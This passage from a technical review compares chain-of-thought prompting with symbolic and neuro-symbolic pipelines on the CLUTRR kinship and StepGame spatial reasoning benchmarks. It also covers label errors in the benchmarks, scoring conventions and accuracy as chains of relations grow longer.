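Amanda is Verdie's sibling and Kyle is Amanda's grandparent, so Kyle is also Verdie's grandparent. Verdie is then Kyle's grandchild and, because she is female, his granddaughter. Only one of the rules used here composes two relations. The others drop the gender, reverse the relation, and restore the gender at the end, much as CLUTRR's own 16 gender-free rules do.

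Nobody has to tell the solver which path to follow. It works out everything that follows from the facts, including relations that the question doesn't ask about. It can also keep two possibilities open, which a table with one entry per pair cannot do:

```
parent(A, B); parent_in_law(A, B) :- parent(C, A), grandparent(C, B).
```

The semicolon means "or". Henry is Amanda's parent and Kyle is her grandparent, so Kyle is either Henry's parent or his parent-in-law. The story doesn't specify which, but Verdie is Kyle's granddaughter either way. Other rules exclude impossible families, such as one in which two people are both spouses and siblings.

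On 400 stories from an updated version of CLUTRR's generator, the system answered 363 correctly. Yang and colleagues traced 21 of the 37 failures to GPT-3's reading and 16 to mistakes in the data, so again none came from composing the relations. But all of these stories have a chain of three relations. They skipped CLUTRR's length test because answer set programming handles any combination of rules. That argument is sound for the solver, but without the length test, their CLUTRR scores don't measure how well GPT-3 reads longer stories.

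### Programs written by the language model

A language model can also write the program that answers the question. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, reprint part of its CLUTRR prompt and compare it with a design of their own. In one example from the prompt, Dorothy takes her daughter Michelle and her mother Gabrielle car shopping, and the question is how Michelle is related to Gabrielle. The Faithful Chain-of-Thought program, without its comments, is:

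```
relation(Michelle, Dorothy) = daughter
relation(Dorothy, Gabrielle) = daughter
relation(Michelle, Gabrielle) =
    relation(Michelle, Dorothy) @ relation(Dorothy, Gabrielle)
```

Here the person named first holds the role, so Michelle is Dorothy's daughter. "@" means "compose". The comments split the question into smaller ones and quote the sentence that supports each fact. An ordinary program then runs the last line and looks up the composition, which gives "granddaughter".

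The lookup is reliable, but it depends on the path and the order of steps that the language model chose beforehand. The model must also reverse the relation between Dorothy and Michelle if the story states it the other way round. A mistake in any of these gives a wrong answer even if every lookup is correct.

SatLM leaves the path to the solver as well. For the same story, the model writes only:

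```
relation(Dorothy, Michelle) = (mother, daughter)
relation(Dorothy, Gabrielle) = (daughter, mother)
solve(relation(Michelle, Gabrielle))
```

Each pair gives both people's roles, so the model inverts the relation as it reads and the solver doesn't have to infer anyone's gender. Ye and colleagues pass these lines, with a set of composition rules, to Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together. Z3 searches for a relation between Michelle and Gabrielle that follows from the stated facts.

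To see what the solver adds, Ye and colleagues also had the language model, code-davinci-002, work out the answer in words from the same kind of fact list. They examined 40 questions that the solver answered correctly and the model got wrong. In 19 of them the model chose a wrong sequence of steps, and in the other 21 it composed two relations incorrectly.

One of the wrong sequences came from a question about how Ruth is related to Annie. The facts include that Rosa's daughter is Melissa, Melissa's sister is Annie and Rosa's sister is Ruth, so Ruth is Annie's aunt. The model started from Rosa, went to another daughter, Lisa, then returned to Rosa, writing that "Rosa's mother is Rosa", and ended with "niece". A shortest path never visits the same person twice, so breadth-first search could not have made this mistake. In a composition error from a story with six facts, the model had written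 that James was Joanne's grandfather, but in its working it then called him her father and concluded from this that he was the son of Joanne's mother, Helen.

If these 40 cases are typical, a program that only executes the model's plan prevents about half of such errors. The full results are consistent with this. Ye and colleagues tested both designs with code-davinci-002 on 1,042 CLUTRR stories with chains of up to ten relations, after showing the model examples with chains of only two or three. Faithful Chain-of-Thought's program prompt scored 58.9%, and SatLM scored 68.3%.

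| Outcome, % of questions | Faithful Chain-of-Thought prompt | SatLM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 58.9 | 68.3 |
| Wrong answer | 21.0 | 7.7 |
| No answer: program or formula error | 20.1 | 3.5 |
| No answer: facts contradict each other | – | 15.5 |
| No answer: more than one relation possible | – | 5.0 |

The two designs fail to answer about equally often, so SatLM's advantage comes from giving fewer wrong answers. When it answers, it is right 89.9% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the other design. Part of this advantage comes from the solver, Z3, detecting contradictions. In one story the model recorded Gloria's relation to her brother Jeff as "daughter", and Z3 found that the facts could not all be true. An executor that follows a single path through the facts has nothing to compare them with. But Z3 cannot detect misreadings that are consistent with all the other facts, and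 these account for some of the 7.7% of questions that SatLM answers wrongly.

### Weighted rules learned from answers

In all the systems described so far, a fact is either on the list or not. Zhang and colleagues' DSR-LM gives each fact a probability and each rule a weight, and adjusts both during training.

The language model that reads the story is RoBERTa, which has about 123 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It processes the story in overlapping windows of one to three sentences. For every ordered pair of people in a window, it assigns a probability to each of 20 relations and to "no relation". A story with four people and three windows can yield 3 × 12 × 21 = 756 candidate facts, most with very low probabilities.

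A reasoning engine called Scallop composes these facts and multiplies their probabilities along each proof. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the reader gives a probability of 0.9 that D's brother is R and 0.8 that R's daughter is K. If the rule itself counts fully, the probability that K is D's niece is:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

When several proofs lead to the same relation, Scallop combines them using weighted model counting, which avoids counting a shared fact twice. The system answers with the most probable relation. On a chain of ten facts, each with a probability of 0.9, a single proof has a probability of only about 0.35. This is the r^k of the simple error model, applied to the system's confidence. The answer can still be right if every other relation scores lower.

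Multiplication also makes it possible to train the system from final answers alone, without anyone marking which sentence states which relation. Suppose the correct answer in the example is "niece". Raising the brother probability from 0.9 to 0.91 raises the niece probability by 0.008, and raising the daughter probability by the same amount raises it by 0.009. Training uses these rates of change to raise the probabilities of facts and rules that lead to correct answers and lower the probabilities of those that lead to wrong ones. The reader trained this way identified 84.69% of single relations correctly, nearly as many as the 85.32% identified by a reader trained on labelled relations.

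A language model makes the first guesses at the rules by completing phrases like those Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3. Twenty relations allow 20³ = 8,000 possible rules, and the system uses the 150 with the highest weights at test time. Training corrected 11 rules that the language model had got wrong. Of the 92 strongest rules after training, 70 were among the 92 that Zhang and colleagues had written by hand.

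DSR-LM was trained on chains of two and three relations and tested on chains of two to ten. From story text, it scored 60.98% with the learned rules and 61.34% with the hand-written ones. This difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, so the learned rules were not what limited its accuracy.

The system still uses human knowledge, in the form of constraints that Zhang and colleagues wrote, such as "if A is B's father, then B is A's son or daughter". Training penalizes the system when its facts break a constraint. The final answer is a weak training signal because wrong facts can lead to a correct answer, and the constraints rule out many of those cases. Without them, accuracy fell to 51.48%.

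### Composition without reading

Zhang and colleagues also tested their rule learner on graph input, which requires no reading of text. For example, in the record about Donald, Michael and Dorothy that Li and Minervini reprint, the people are numbered 0, 1 and 2. The link from 0 to 1 is labeled "father", the link from 1 to 2 is labeled "sister", and the question is how 2 is related to 0.

The rule weights started at random this time, so the system had no help from a language model. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a graph attention network and with Conditional Theorem Provers (CTP), a system by Minervini and colleagues. They trained on chains of two and three relations and tested on chains of four to ten.

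| System | How it composes relations | Accuracy, k = 4 to 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DSR's rule learner | Learned table of weighted rules | 98.81 |
| CTP | Learned rules for splitting a goal | 95.57 |
| Graph attention network | Learned mixing of neighbours' vectors | 39.05 |

CTP works backwards from the question. To prove that Morty is Rick's grandchild, it splits the goal into two smaller ones: someone must be Rick's child, and Morty must be that person's child. It repeats this until the smaller goals match stated facts. An older kind of prover tried every rule on every goal, which made it too slow for large problems. CTP trains a small network to produce only a few suitable rules for each goal.

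Relations in CTP are vectors, or lists of numbers, and two relations match to a degree between 0 and 1. A proof's score is that of its weakest match, and the prover keeps the highest-scoring proof. Unlike a product, this minimum doesn't shrink just because the chain is longer. Minervini and colleagues could translate the learned vectors back into readable rules, such as "a child of one's spouse is one's own child." Their version of the task has nine relation types that don't distinguish gender, and CTP cannot take a story as input.

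The 39.05% for the graph attention network looks too low. Li and Minervini's results for the same type of network, with the same training lengths, average about 56% over k = 4 to 10. Their LSTM, which received the relations in path order, averages about 81%. Learned composition without explicit rules can therefore do much better than it did in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, although it still falls well short of the rule learners.

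Explicit rules extend to longer chains because Zhang and colleagues programmed the composing step themselves. When a rule covers two neighbouring relations, the program adds the resulting relation to its facts in the same form as a stated one, so the same step can use it again. Training only has to fill in the table of rules, and chains of two and three relations contain nearly all the pairs that longer chains need.

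The graph attention network gives each person a vector and repeatedly mixes in the vectors of neighbouring people. It then condenses the graph into one vector of fixed size, from which a final layer predicts the answer. Training does not force the vector for "son's brother" to equal the vector for "son", as long as the final layer labels both correctly. Such differences may do no harm after three links, but after ten the final layer probably receives vectors unlike any in its training. A table lookup removes these differences at every step, because its output is always one of the 20 relations.

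DSR-LM's 60.98% on story text is about 38 points below the 98.81%. The test lengths differ slightly, but the composing step is the same in both cases, so nearly all of the gap must come from reading the stories.

### Where the rules come from

| System | What finds the path | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Ma's pipeline | Breadth-first search | Language models' written steps, then CLUTRR's own table |
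| LLM-ASP | Solver | Researchers |
| Faithful Chain-of-Thought | Language model | Researchers |
| SatLM | Solver | Researchers |
| DSR-LM on story text | Reasoning engine | Language model's guesses, adjusted on training answers |
| DSR's rule learner on graphs | Reasoning engine | Training answers |
| CTP | Learned splitting of goals | Training answers |

A model that answers by chain-of-thought prompting usually has to supply the composition rules itself. People supply the rules for LLM-ASP and SatLM, so these systems may outperform prompting because they apply rules reliably or because their rules are better. A program with the rules that Sinha and colleagues used to generate CLUTRR also reproduces the benchmark's conventions. A prompted model can lose points for departing from those conventions even if it has an accurate grasp of kinship.

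A system that learns the rules from training answers doesn't need an expert to write them, but it still has an advantage over a prompted model. DSR-LM was trained on 10,000 CLUTRR questions with their answers, from which it could learn the benchmark's conventions as well as the rules. A model with eight examples in its prompt had far less information to use.

Chen and Ma come closest to using a language model's own rules. They collected written solutions to two-relation stories and ran Popper, a program that searches for rules consistent with the correct solutions and not with the incorrect ones. But they then checked the result against a table derived from CLUTRR and added any missing entries, so the pipeline runs on a complete, correct table regardless of which rules the model could supply.

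A cleaner test would give the prompted model and the program the same rules. Zhu and colleagues did part of this by putting a rule library and the correct path in GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 still answered only 36% of the ten-relation questions correctly, so missing rules cannot explain all of its errors on long chains.

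## Wrong labels, ambiguous stories and scoring in CLUTRR

A comparison of prompting and symbolic pipelines on CLUTRR is reliable only if the benchmark's answers are correct. Some stories contradict their labels, and others allow two answers. Researchers also present and score the stories differently, so published scores are not always comparable.

### The audit of versions 1.0 and 1.3

LLM-ASP, the pipeline that passes facts extracted by GPT-3 to a logic solver, is well suited to finding faulty questions because, when its answer differs from the label, a person can check the facts against the story to see whether GPT-3 extracted them incorrectly. Yang and colleagues first ran it on the original release of CLUTRR, version 1.0. It scored much lower than they expected, which they attributed to mistakes in the crowd-written passages and family graphs that made no sense. CLUTRR's creators had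 since published new generator code, version 1.3, which fixed part of the problem. Yang and colleagues used it to make 400 new stories, 100 of each type. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Type of story | Version 1.0 | Version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.5 | 97.0 |
| With a supporting fact | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| With an irrelevant fact | 74.8 | 92.0 |
| With a disconnected fact | 67.4 | 90.0 |

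Yang and colleagues attribute 16 of the 37 failures on version 1.3 to faulty stories and the other 21 to misreading. In nine of the 16 faulty stories, the graph was right but the sentence for the extra fact named the wrong person. For example, one label makes Bruno Maryann's uncle, but the story includes the sentence "Maryann told her son Bruno to give the dog a bath". The story appears to fit a pattern that Yang and colleagues describe with letters in place of names. Maryann has a son, the son has a grandmother, and the grandmother's brother is Bruno. CLUTRR treats a son's grandmother as one's own mother, so Bruno is Maryann's uncle. The extra fact should have been that Maryann is the son's mother, but the sentence has Bruno's name in place of the son's. Taken literally, the story makes Bruno both Maryann's uncle and her son.

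Five other stories had impossible graphs. In one, the chain made a woman a girl's aunt, while the extra fact made her the wife of the girl's father. One story had the label "mother" where "mother-in-law" was correct. In the last, a sentence about someone's two grandsons was meant to show that they were brothers, but they could have been cousins.

At least ten of the 16 faults therefore involved the extra fact, which clean stories don't have. A supporting fact joins two people already on the chain, so a mistake in it can contradict the chain directly. This probably explains why the pipeline did worst on stories with supporting facts in version 1.3.

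These error rates don't apply to long chains, because the audit covered only three-relation stories from CLUTRR's noise-robustness task. Of the six ready-made CLUTRR datasets that Li and Minervini list, two test models on clean chains of up to ten relations, and four test robustness to noise on chains of two or three.

The version 1.3 stories are new, and Yang and colleagues sorted the individual errors only for that version, so the rise from 68.5% to 97.0% doesn't mean that 28.5% of the original clean stories had wrong labels either. Two of their other results do suggest that the data lowered the pipeline's accuracy. On CLUTRR-S, a variant with plain sentences such as "Jon is Carol's brother", the pipeline answered 562 of 563 questions correctly, so its rules were sound. The pipeline also scored 62% on one version 1.0 file of stories with supporting facts and 83% on another. The test files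 average about 125 stories, so chance is unlikely to explain this gap. Some of the gap may come from the prompt, whose eight examples were from the training data that accompanies the higher-scoring file.

Some failures are also hard to classify as either data errors or misreadings. At least four of the 21 sentences that GPT-3 misread contradict the usual gender of a name, as in "Elizabeth is the uncle of Leopold". Two others lacked a full stop, and GPT-3 read them correctly once it was added. A stricter auditor might attribute more than 16 of the 37 failures to the data.

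### Labels in the long-chain test

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (November 2026) provides the best check on the labels for long chains. For the paper, Mostafa Mohsenvand of the MIT Media Lab trained a small neural network layer that learns a table of composition rules and applies it repeatedly. Given the true graph behind each story, the layer matched the benchmark's answer for 1,039 of 1,048 test stories, including all 826 with five to ten relations. On the other long-chain test set, it matched 1,139 of 1,146.

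The layer had learned exactly the 62 rules that the benchmark uses. Mohsenvand chose the training method after scoring four earlier versions on the test stories. This would weaken a claim about how well the layer learns, but it matters much less for checking whether CLUTRR's rules lead from the graphs to the labelled answers.

The nine misses are all among the 222 stories with two to four relations. In each, CLUTRR's own rules produce two different answers, but the label includes only one. For example, suppose Ann's husband is Bob, Bob's son is Carl, and Carl's grandmother is Dora. If we combine the relations from the left, Carl is Ann's son, and the rules treat a son's grandmother as a mother, so Dora is Ann's mother. If we start from the right, Dora is Bob's mother, so she is Ann's mother-in-law. These stories can lower a system's score on this test by at most 0.9 percentage points, and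 they don't affect its score on chains of five or more relations.

Mohsenvand's result suggests that, for long chains, the generator's graphs almost always lead to the right labels. Any remaining faults should therefore be mostly mismatches between the graph and the story text. This is an inference, since Mohsenvand did not check the wording of the stories.

A label can also follow from the graph and still be only one of several defensible answers. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a system called Path-of-Thoughts, gives three examples. In one, Hampton's father is Chester, Hampton's sister is Serena, and Serena's grandfather is Orville. The question is how Orville is related to Chester. Orville could be Chester's father or father-in-law, because he could be Serena's paternal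 or maternal grandfather. CLUTRR's convention favours "father".

Even the list of acceptable answers can contain mistakes. In another of the three stories, Nick's brother has a son whose grandmother is Daisie. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues list "mother" and "mother-in-law" as Daisie's possible relations to Nick. "Mother-in-law" is wrong because, if Daisie is the boy's maternal grandmother, she is the brother's mother-in-law, not Nick's.

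### The highest possible score from story text

Nobody knows what a perfect reader would score on the long stories. The generator assembles them from short crowd-written passages, so a longer story is more likely to include a faulty one. If 3% of three-relation passages had a fault that spoils the answer, and faults were independent, about 10% of ten-relation stories would be unanswerable. If 10% of passages had such a fault, about 30% would be. Faulty text can therefore make accuracy fall as stories get longer, even for a system that reads and reasons perfectly.

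Other evidence suggests that most stories are answerable. When Sinha and colleagues gave trained annotators unlimited time, the annotators solved every puzzle, although people can often work out what a garbled sentence should have said. GPT-5 scored 73.2% when asked directly, so the best possible score is at least roughly that high, apart from lucky guesses.

The limit may be higher for systems that train on the benchmark. Yang and colleagues found that about 10.7% of the labels were wrong in the StepGame sample they checked. SynSup, a trained model, still scored 98.6% on one-relation questions, compared with 92.6% for their pipeline. They argue that SynSup had learned to repeat the dataset's mistakes. A system trained on CLUTRR, such as DSR-LM, could likewise learn its regular mistakes.

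A hand audit of the long stories would settle the question. Each CLUTRR record stores the story with its facts, each character's gender and the answer. Auditors could solve each story without seeing the label, then compare its sentences with the stored facts. The 826 long stories would take one person about 83 hours at the trained annotators' pace of six minutes per story, though the longest ones would probably take more than six minutes each.

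Without such an audit, a score of 70% on story text doesn't show that a system failed on the other 30%. Comparing two systems on the same stories removes part of the problem, because the same faults affect both. But a fault may lower a symbolic pipeline's score more, because a strict solver can stop when the facts contradict each other, whereas a prompted model can ignore the contradictory sentence and give the intended answer.

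### Scoring and input conventions

Path-of-Thoughts follows every path it finds between the two people and can return several answers. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues count a question as correct if any of those answers matches the label. Zhu and colleagues marked a GPT-4 answer wrong if its last sentence named more than one relation, so they could reject a reply of "father or father-in-law" that Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues would accept.

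Path-of-Thoughts used GPT-4o to read the stories and a solver to compose the relations. It answered about 680 of 1,048 questions correctly (64.9%) when it followed only the shortest path, and about 710 (67.8%) when it followed every path. The difference of three percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the extra answers raise the score. Some of the gain is real, since a second path can avoid a fact that GPT-4o misread. But the scoring rule doesn't penalize wrong answers from extra paths, so the gain overstates how much the system would improve if it had to choose one answer.

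In the released stories, every name is in square brackets, and the two people in the question are given separately. Mohsenvand took the people from the brackets, and Yang and colleagues kept the brackets in their prompts. For Path-of-Thoughts, Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues removed the brackets and added the question to the story as an ordinary sentence, such as "How should Marion address Bird?" This is closer to how someone would ask a language model, but it makes reading harder.

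One of their example stories shows why. It includes the words "his father Edd Washington and his uncle Bird went to the movies", where a full stop is missing between Edd and Washington, who are two people. Without brackets to separate the names, "Edd Washington" looks like one man's full name. Some names in the examples, such as Bird, Friend and Young, are also ordinary words.

The list of permitted answers also affects scores. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3 without such a list, it lost marks for answers like "stepdaughter". Mohsenvand limited the language model to 20 relation words, which rules out those answers and makes a lucky guess more likely.

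The lists of relations can differ even within one study. The direct prompts in the Path-of-Thoughts comparison offered 24 relations, including four for great-grandparents and great-grandchildren, who cannot occur in CLUTRR's three-generation families. The chain-of-thought prompts left out those four and added "sister-in-law", for a total of 21. Some of the difference in results between the two kinds of prompt may therefore come from the lists rather than the written steps.

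Every label also depends on gender. A system that follows the chain correctly but mistakes an aunt for a man answers "uncle" and gets no credit. Systems that work from text must infer gender from pronouns, relation words and first names. LLM-ASP's gender prompt allows only "male" and "female", while the Path-of-Thoughts prompt also allows "unknown".

First names usually indicate a character's gender, but not always. The third of the ambiguous stories mentions Maymie's "grandfather, Elizabeth" and asks what Elizabeth is to Maymie's father, Nicholas. The accepted answers are "father" and "father-in-law", so a model that inferred Elizabeth's gender from the name instead of the word "grandfather" would get it wrong. Elizabeth is also a man in the stories Yang and colleagues generated, which suggests the mistake is in the generator's list of names.

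## Prompting and symbolic pipelines compared by chain length

Published scores for prompting and for symbolic pipelines are often based on different stories and marking rules, so the most useful studies test both on the same questions. An early 2022 comparison by chain length used weak models and a loose standard for a correct answer. Chen and Ma published a much fuller comparison in July 2026.

### A language model that imitates Prolog

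The programming language Prolog answers queries by backward chaining from a goal to known facts. In *The Impact of Symbolic Representations on In-context Learning for Few-shot Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had language models carry out a similar search over CLUTRR's facts. They call the method Language Models as Logic Programmers (LMLP).

LMLP starts with a relation to prove, for example that Joseph's sister is Katherine. It then works as follows:

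1. A program finds a worked example with the same target relation. One such example proves that George's sister is Nancy, because George's brother is Dale and Dale's sister is Nancy. The prompt gives the example with letters in place of names, then with the names, and then states the new goal.
2. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, writes ten candidate sentences for the next step.
3. A second model scores how similar each candidate is to each stored fact about Joseph, and the program selects the fact with the highest score.
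4. The program adds that fact to the prompt. If the fact leads to Katherine, the search ends. Otherwise the program repeats steps 2 and 3 from the person it has reached, up to a fixed number of steps.

GPT-2 only suggests where to go next. Every step in the finished path is a stored fact that begins with the person the previous step ended with.

For chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-3 received a worked example and a story in words, then wrote the whole path and the final relation in a single output. The examples for both methods had two to four relations, and the test stories had five to ten. Five people judged whether each path was plausible and implied the target relation. A later version of the paper, retitled *Evaluating Step-by-Step Reasoning through Symbolic Verification*, added newer models, including Mistral 7B. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

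| k | GPT-3, chain of thought | GPT-2, LMLP | GPT-2, LMLP with a random example | Mistral 7B, chain of thought | Mistral 7B, LMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 33 | 29 | 31 | 50 |
| 6 | 14 | 25 | 21 | 28 | 52 |
| 7 | 10 | 26 | 23 | 23 | 47 |
| 8 | 15 | 36 | 31 | 22 | 52 |
| 9 | 9 | 30 | 16 | 11 | 47 |
| 10 | 12 | 48 | 39 | 12 | 47 |
| Mean | 13 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 49 |

The contrast is clearest for Mistral, whose accuracy fell from 31% to 12% with chain-of-thought prompting but stayed near 50% with LMLP. The GPT-3 figures are less certain because the later version lists them under GPT-2.

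However, the two methods solved different problems. LMLP received the true facts and the relation to prove, so it only had to find a path. The prompted model had to read the story, find the path and work out the relation. The rule in the prompt also explains only part of LMLP's lead. LMLP averaged 27% with a randomly chosen example and 20% with no example, compared with GPT-3's 13%. Much of the lead must therefore come from knowing the target and being limited to stored facts.

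One published example also shows how lenient the marking could be. The question concerns Charles and his aunt Margaret, who are connected in the story through Charles's mother, Ellen. LMLP's path went from Charles to his sister Nadia, then from Nadia to her aunt Margaret. The paper marks this path as correct, but the story never states that Margaret is Nadia's aunt. LMLP's store included 5,210 facts from shorter stories about other families, whose members share the same pool of first names, so the fact it used was probably about a different Nadia and Margaret.

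On the same question, the chain-of-thought answer went from Charles to Nancy, Elizabeth, John and several others, none of whom appear in the story. Restricting each step to a stored fact prevents that kind of error. The experiment is better evidence for this narrower conclusion than for a general ranking of the two approaches.

### CLUTRR scores for Faithful Chain-of-Thought and SatLM

Ye and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2023. Every method in their study had to answer from the story text, and the chain-of-thought, program and solver prompts used the same example stories. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, the model chooses the path and a program composes the relations, while in SatLM a solver does both. The table shows the percentage of CLUTRR questions answered correctly.

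| Method | code-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, 40 samples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| Chain of thought | 40.8 | 45.7 | 41.2 | 34.5 |
| Faithful Chain-of-Thought prompt | 58.9 | 71.9 | 45.9 | 41.2 |
| SatLM | 68.3 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 58.2 |

With or without chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 scored about 41%. Its score rose by 18 points when a program composed the family relations, and by another nine when a solver chose the path.

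When the model reasoned in words from its own fact list, it scored 48.9%, eight points more than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The 40 errors described earlier came from this variant. Using the solver added another 19 points. So the solver accounted for about 70% of SatLM's lead over prompting, and stating the facts before reasoning accounted for the rest.

The second column shows self-consistency with 40 sampled answers, which raised SatLM's score by 12 points and the chain-of-thought score by only five. SatLM gives no answer to 24% of questions when it has one attempt, usually because the facts contradict each other. With 40 attempts, some readings of the story are likely to be consistent, and their answers can win the vote. A chain of thought nearly always ends in some answer, so repeated sampling has fewer unanswered questions to resolve. SatLM's score of 80.1% also means that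 at least about four-fifths of these stories lead to the labelled answer, apart from lucky guesses.

SatLM's lead over chain-of-thought prompting depended heavily on the language model. It was 9 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 28 with code-davinci-002, although the two models scored almost the same with chain-of-thought prompting. Both used the same solver, so the difference must come from the facts the models wrote for it.

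Ye and colleagues combined all chain lengths into one score, so these results don't show whether the pipeline's lead grows with length. In Zhang, Huang and colleagues' comparison of systems trained on CLUTRR, every system became less accurate as chains got longer, and accuracy fell fastest for the purely neural ones.

### A spatial task with one to ten relations

StepGame provides results for both approaches at every chain length. Its questions ask where one object lies relative to another, and they have the same chain structure as CLUTRR's. The version Yang and colleagues used also adds irrelevant objects that branch off the chain.

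Each composition in CLUTRR produces another relation in the table, which is all the next step needs, but a StepGame solver also has to keep track of distance. For example, two moves to the left followed by one to the right end up on the left, but a solver that shortened "left, left" to "left" would wrongly conclude that the final move cancels it out. Yang and colleagues' program avoids this by adding coordinates and converting the total into a direction at the end.

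GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) answered the first 100 questions at each length, with and without written steps. The pipeline used an older version, text-davinci-002, to extract the facts and answered the first 1,000. The last two columns show the pipeline's lead over chain-of-thought prompting, in points, and the accuracy of the trained model SynSup.

| k | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Pipeline | Pipeline's lead | SynSup |
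|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 61 | 92.6 | 32 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 37 | 45 | 89.9 | 45 | 95.0 |
| 3 | 25 | 30 | 89.1 | 59 | 92.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 35 | 93.8 | 59 | 79.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 35 | 92.9 | 58 | 70.3 |
| 6 | 29 | 27 | 91.6 | 65 | 63.4 |
| 7 | 21 | 22 | 91.2 | 69 | 58.7 |
| 8 | 22 | 24 | 90.4 | 66 | 52.1 |
| 9 | 34 | 23 | 89.0 | 66 | 48.4 |
| 10 | 31 | 25 | 88.3 | 63 | 45.7 |

The pipeline's accuracy barely changes as the chains get longer. With about 11% of the labels wrong, a perfect system would score about 89%, and the pipeline was at that level. Wrong labels can't explain the prompted model's 25% accuracy at k = 10.

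In the first row (k = 1), the pipeline leads by 32 points even though there is nothing to compose, so that part of the gap must come from reading the sentence, ignoring the irrelevant objects and, where necessary, reversing the relation. Yang and colleagues had put considerable work into the extraction prompt, which lists, for example, the direction each clock-face position stands for. The gap doubles to between 63 and 69 points for k = 6 to 10, and this increase is a better measure of the effect of chain length than the total gap.

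Yang and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting lowers accuracy on long chains, perhaps because writing more steps gives the model more chances to make a mistake, but the evidence for a loss is weak. For k = 6 to 10, the prompted model averaged 24% with written steps and 27% without, a difference that chance could easily produce with 500 questions. A safer reading is that the steps helped a little on short chains and not at all on long ones.

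The pipeline also needs a capable language model to read the questions. When Yang and colleagues replaced text-davinci-002 with the smaller text-curie-001, accuracy fell at every length, by 30 to 51 points, although the solver and its rules stayed the same.

### Five models in 2026

GPT-3 answered most multi-step questions incorrectly, so its results are weak evidence about current models. Chen and Ma compared prompting and pipelines with five later-generation models. Qwen-3.5 4B, Gemma-4 E4B and LLaMA-3.2 3B are small enough to run on a single graphics card. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 are much larger commercial models.

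Chen and Ma drew 3,073 CLUTRR stories with two to ten relations and reserved 200 of the two-relation stories for learning rules. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model wrote one chain of thought and chose its answer from 21 relation words. In the pipeline, the same model only listed the facts, and a program worked out the answer. The next table shows accuracy in per cent with Chen and Ma's error margins. "Lead" is the pipeline's accuracy minus that of chain-of-thought prompting.

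| Model | Method | k = 2–3 | k = 4–5 | k = 6–7 | k = 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 4B | Chain of thought | 57.0 ± 1.7 | 43.7 ± 3.5 | 25.9 ± 3.5 | 19.1 ± 2.0 |
| | Pipeline | 75.1 ± 1.3 | 70.9 ± 2.9 | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 46.7 ± 4.4 |
| | Lead | 18.1 | 27.2 | 30.8 | 27.6 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | Chain of thought | 65.9 ± 1.9 | 54.1 ± 5.8 | 38.1 ± 6.1 | 14.4 ± 3.2 |
| | Pipeline | 78.4 ± 1.6 | 71.7 ± 4.3 | 54.6 ± 4.4 | 42.2 ± 3.4 |
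| | Lead | 12.4 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 27.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | Chain of thought | 39.5 ± 2.8 | 29.7 ± 1.9 | 28.7 ± 7.2 | 18.7 ± 5.3 |
| | Pipeline | 63.9 ± 2.0 | 54.4 ± 2.2 | 39.9 ± 5.1 | 33.5 ± 6.1 |
| | Lead | 24.5 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 14.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Chain of thought | 86.8 ± 0.9 | 74.2 ± 6.4 | 64.9 ± 9.5 | 56.9 ± 2.8 |
| | Pipeline | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 75.9 ± 3.1 | 71.3 ± 3.0 | 66.8 ± 6.7 |
| | Lead | 2.1 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 9.9 |
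| GPT-5.4 | Chain of thought | 89.2 ± 0.9 | 78.1 ± 2.7 | 68.2 ± 4.7 | 59.9 ± 5.6 |
| | Pipeline | 92.9 ± 1.4 | 80.4 ± 3.9 | 71.8 ± 6.5 | 69.5 ± 3.5 |
| | Lead | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 9.6 |

The pipeline outperformed prompting for every model in every band. Its lead grew from the shortest band to the longest for four models and shrank for LLaMA-3.2 3B.

Both methods lost accuracy as the chains grew. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 29 points with chain-of-thought prompting and by 23 points in the pipeline. Exact composition therefore removed only about a fifth of the decline for GPT-5.4, and about a quarter for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On StepGame, by contrast, the pipeline lost almost no accuracy.

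The growth in the lead is less certain than the lead itself. For GPT-5.4, the lead increased by 6.0 points, but combining the four margins gives an uncertainty of about 6.8 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increase of 7.8 points is about as large as its uncertainty. The increase clearly exceeds its uncertainty only for Gemma, at 15.4 points against 5.3.

This test is probably too strict. The longest band should contain about 1,000 stories, enough that chance alone would move a score of 60% by only about 1.5 points. The published margins are several times larger, which suggests that they measure how much scores varied between subsets of the stories, not the uncertainty in the averages. If so, the increases for the two commercial models are probably real. However, most of each increase comes after k = 5, and nearly all of GPT-5.4's comes in the last band.

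LLaMA's shrinking lead is consistent with composition errors building up. When a model reads poorly, both methods fail on most long stories, so there is little room for a difference between them. In the earlier error model, the lead is r^k × (1 − c^(k−1)). As length grows, the first factor shrinks and the second grows, so the lead rises to a peak and then falls. LLaMA's scores in the shortest band imply that r is about 0.83 and c about 0.71. With those values, the formula predicts a lead of 24 points in the shortest band, 31 in the second, 26 in the third and 19 in the last. The actual lead also fell, but sooner.

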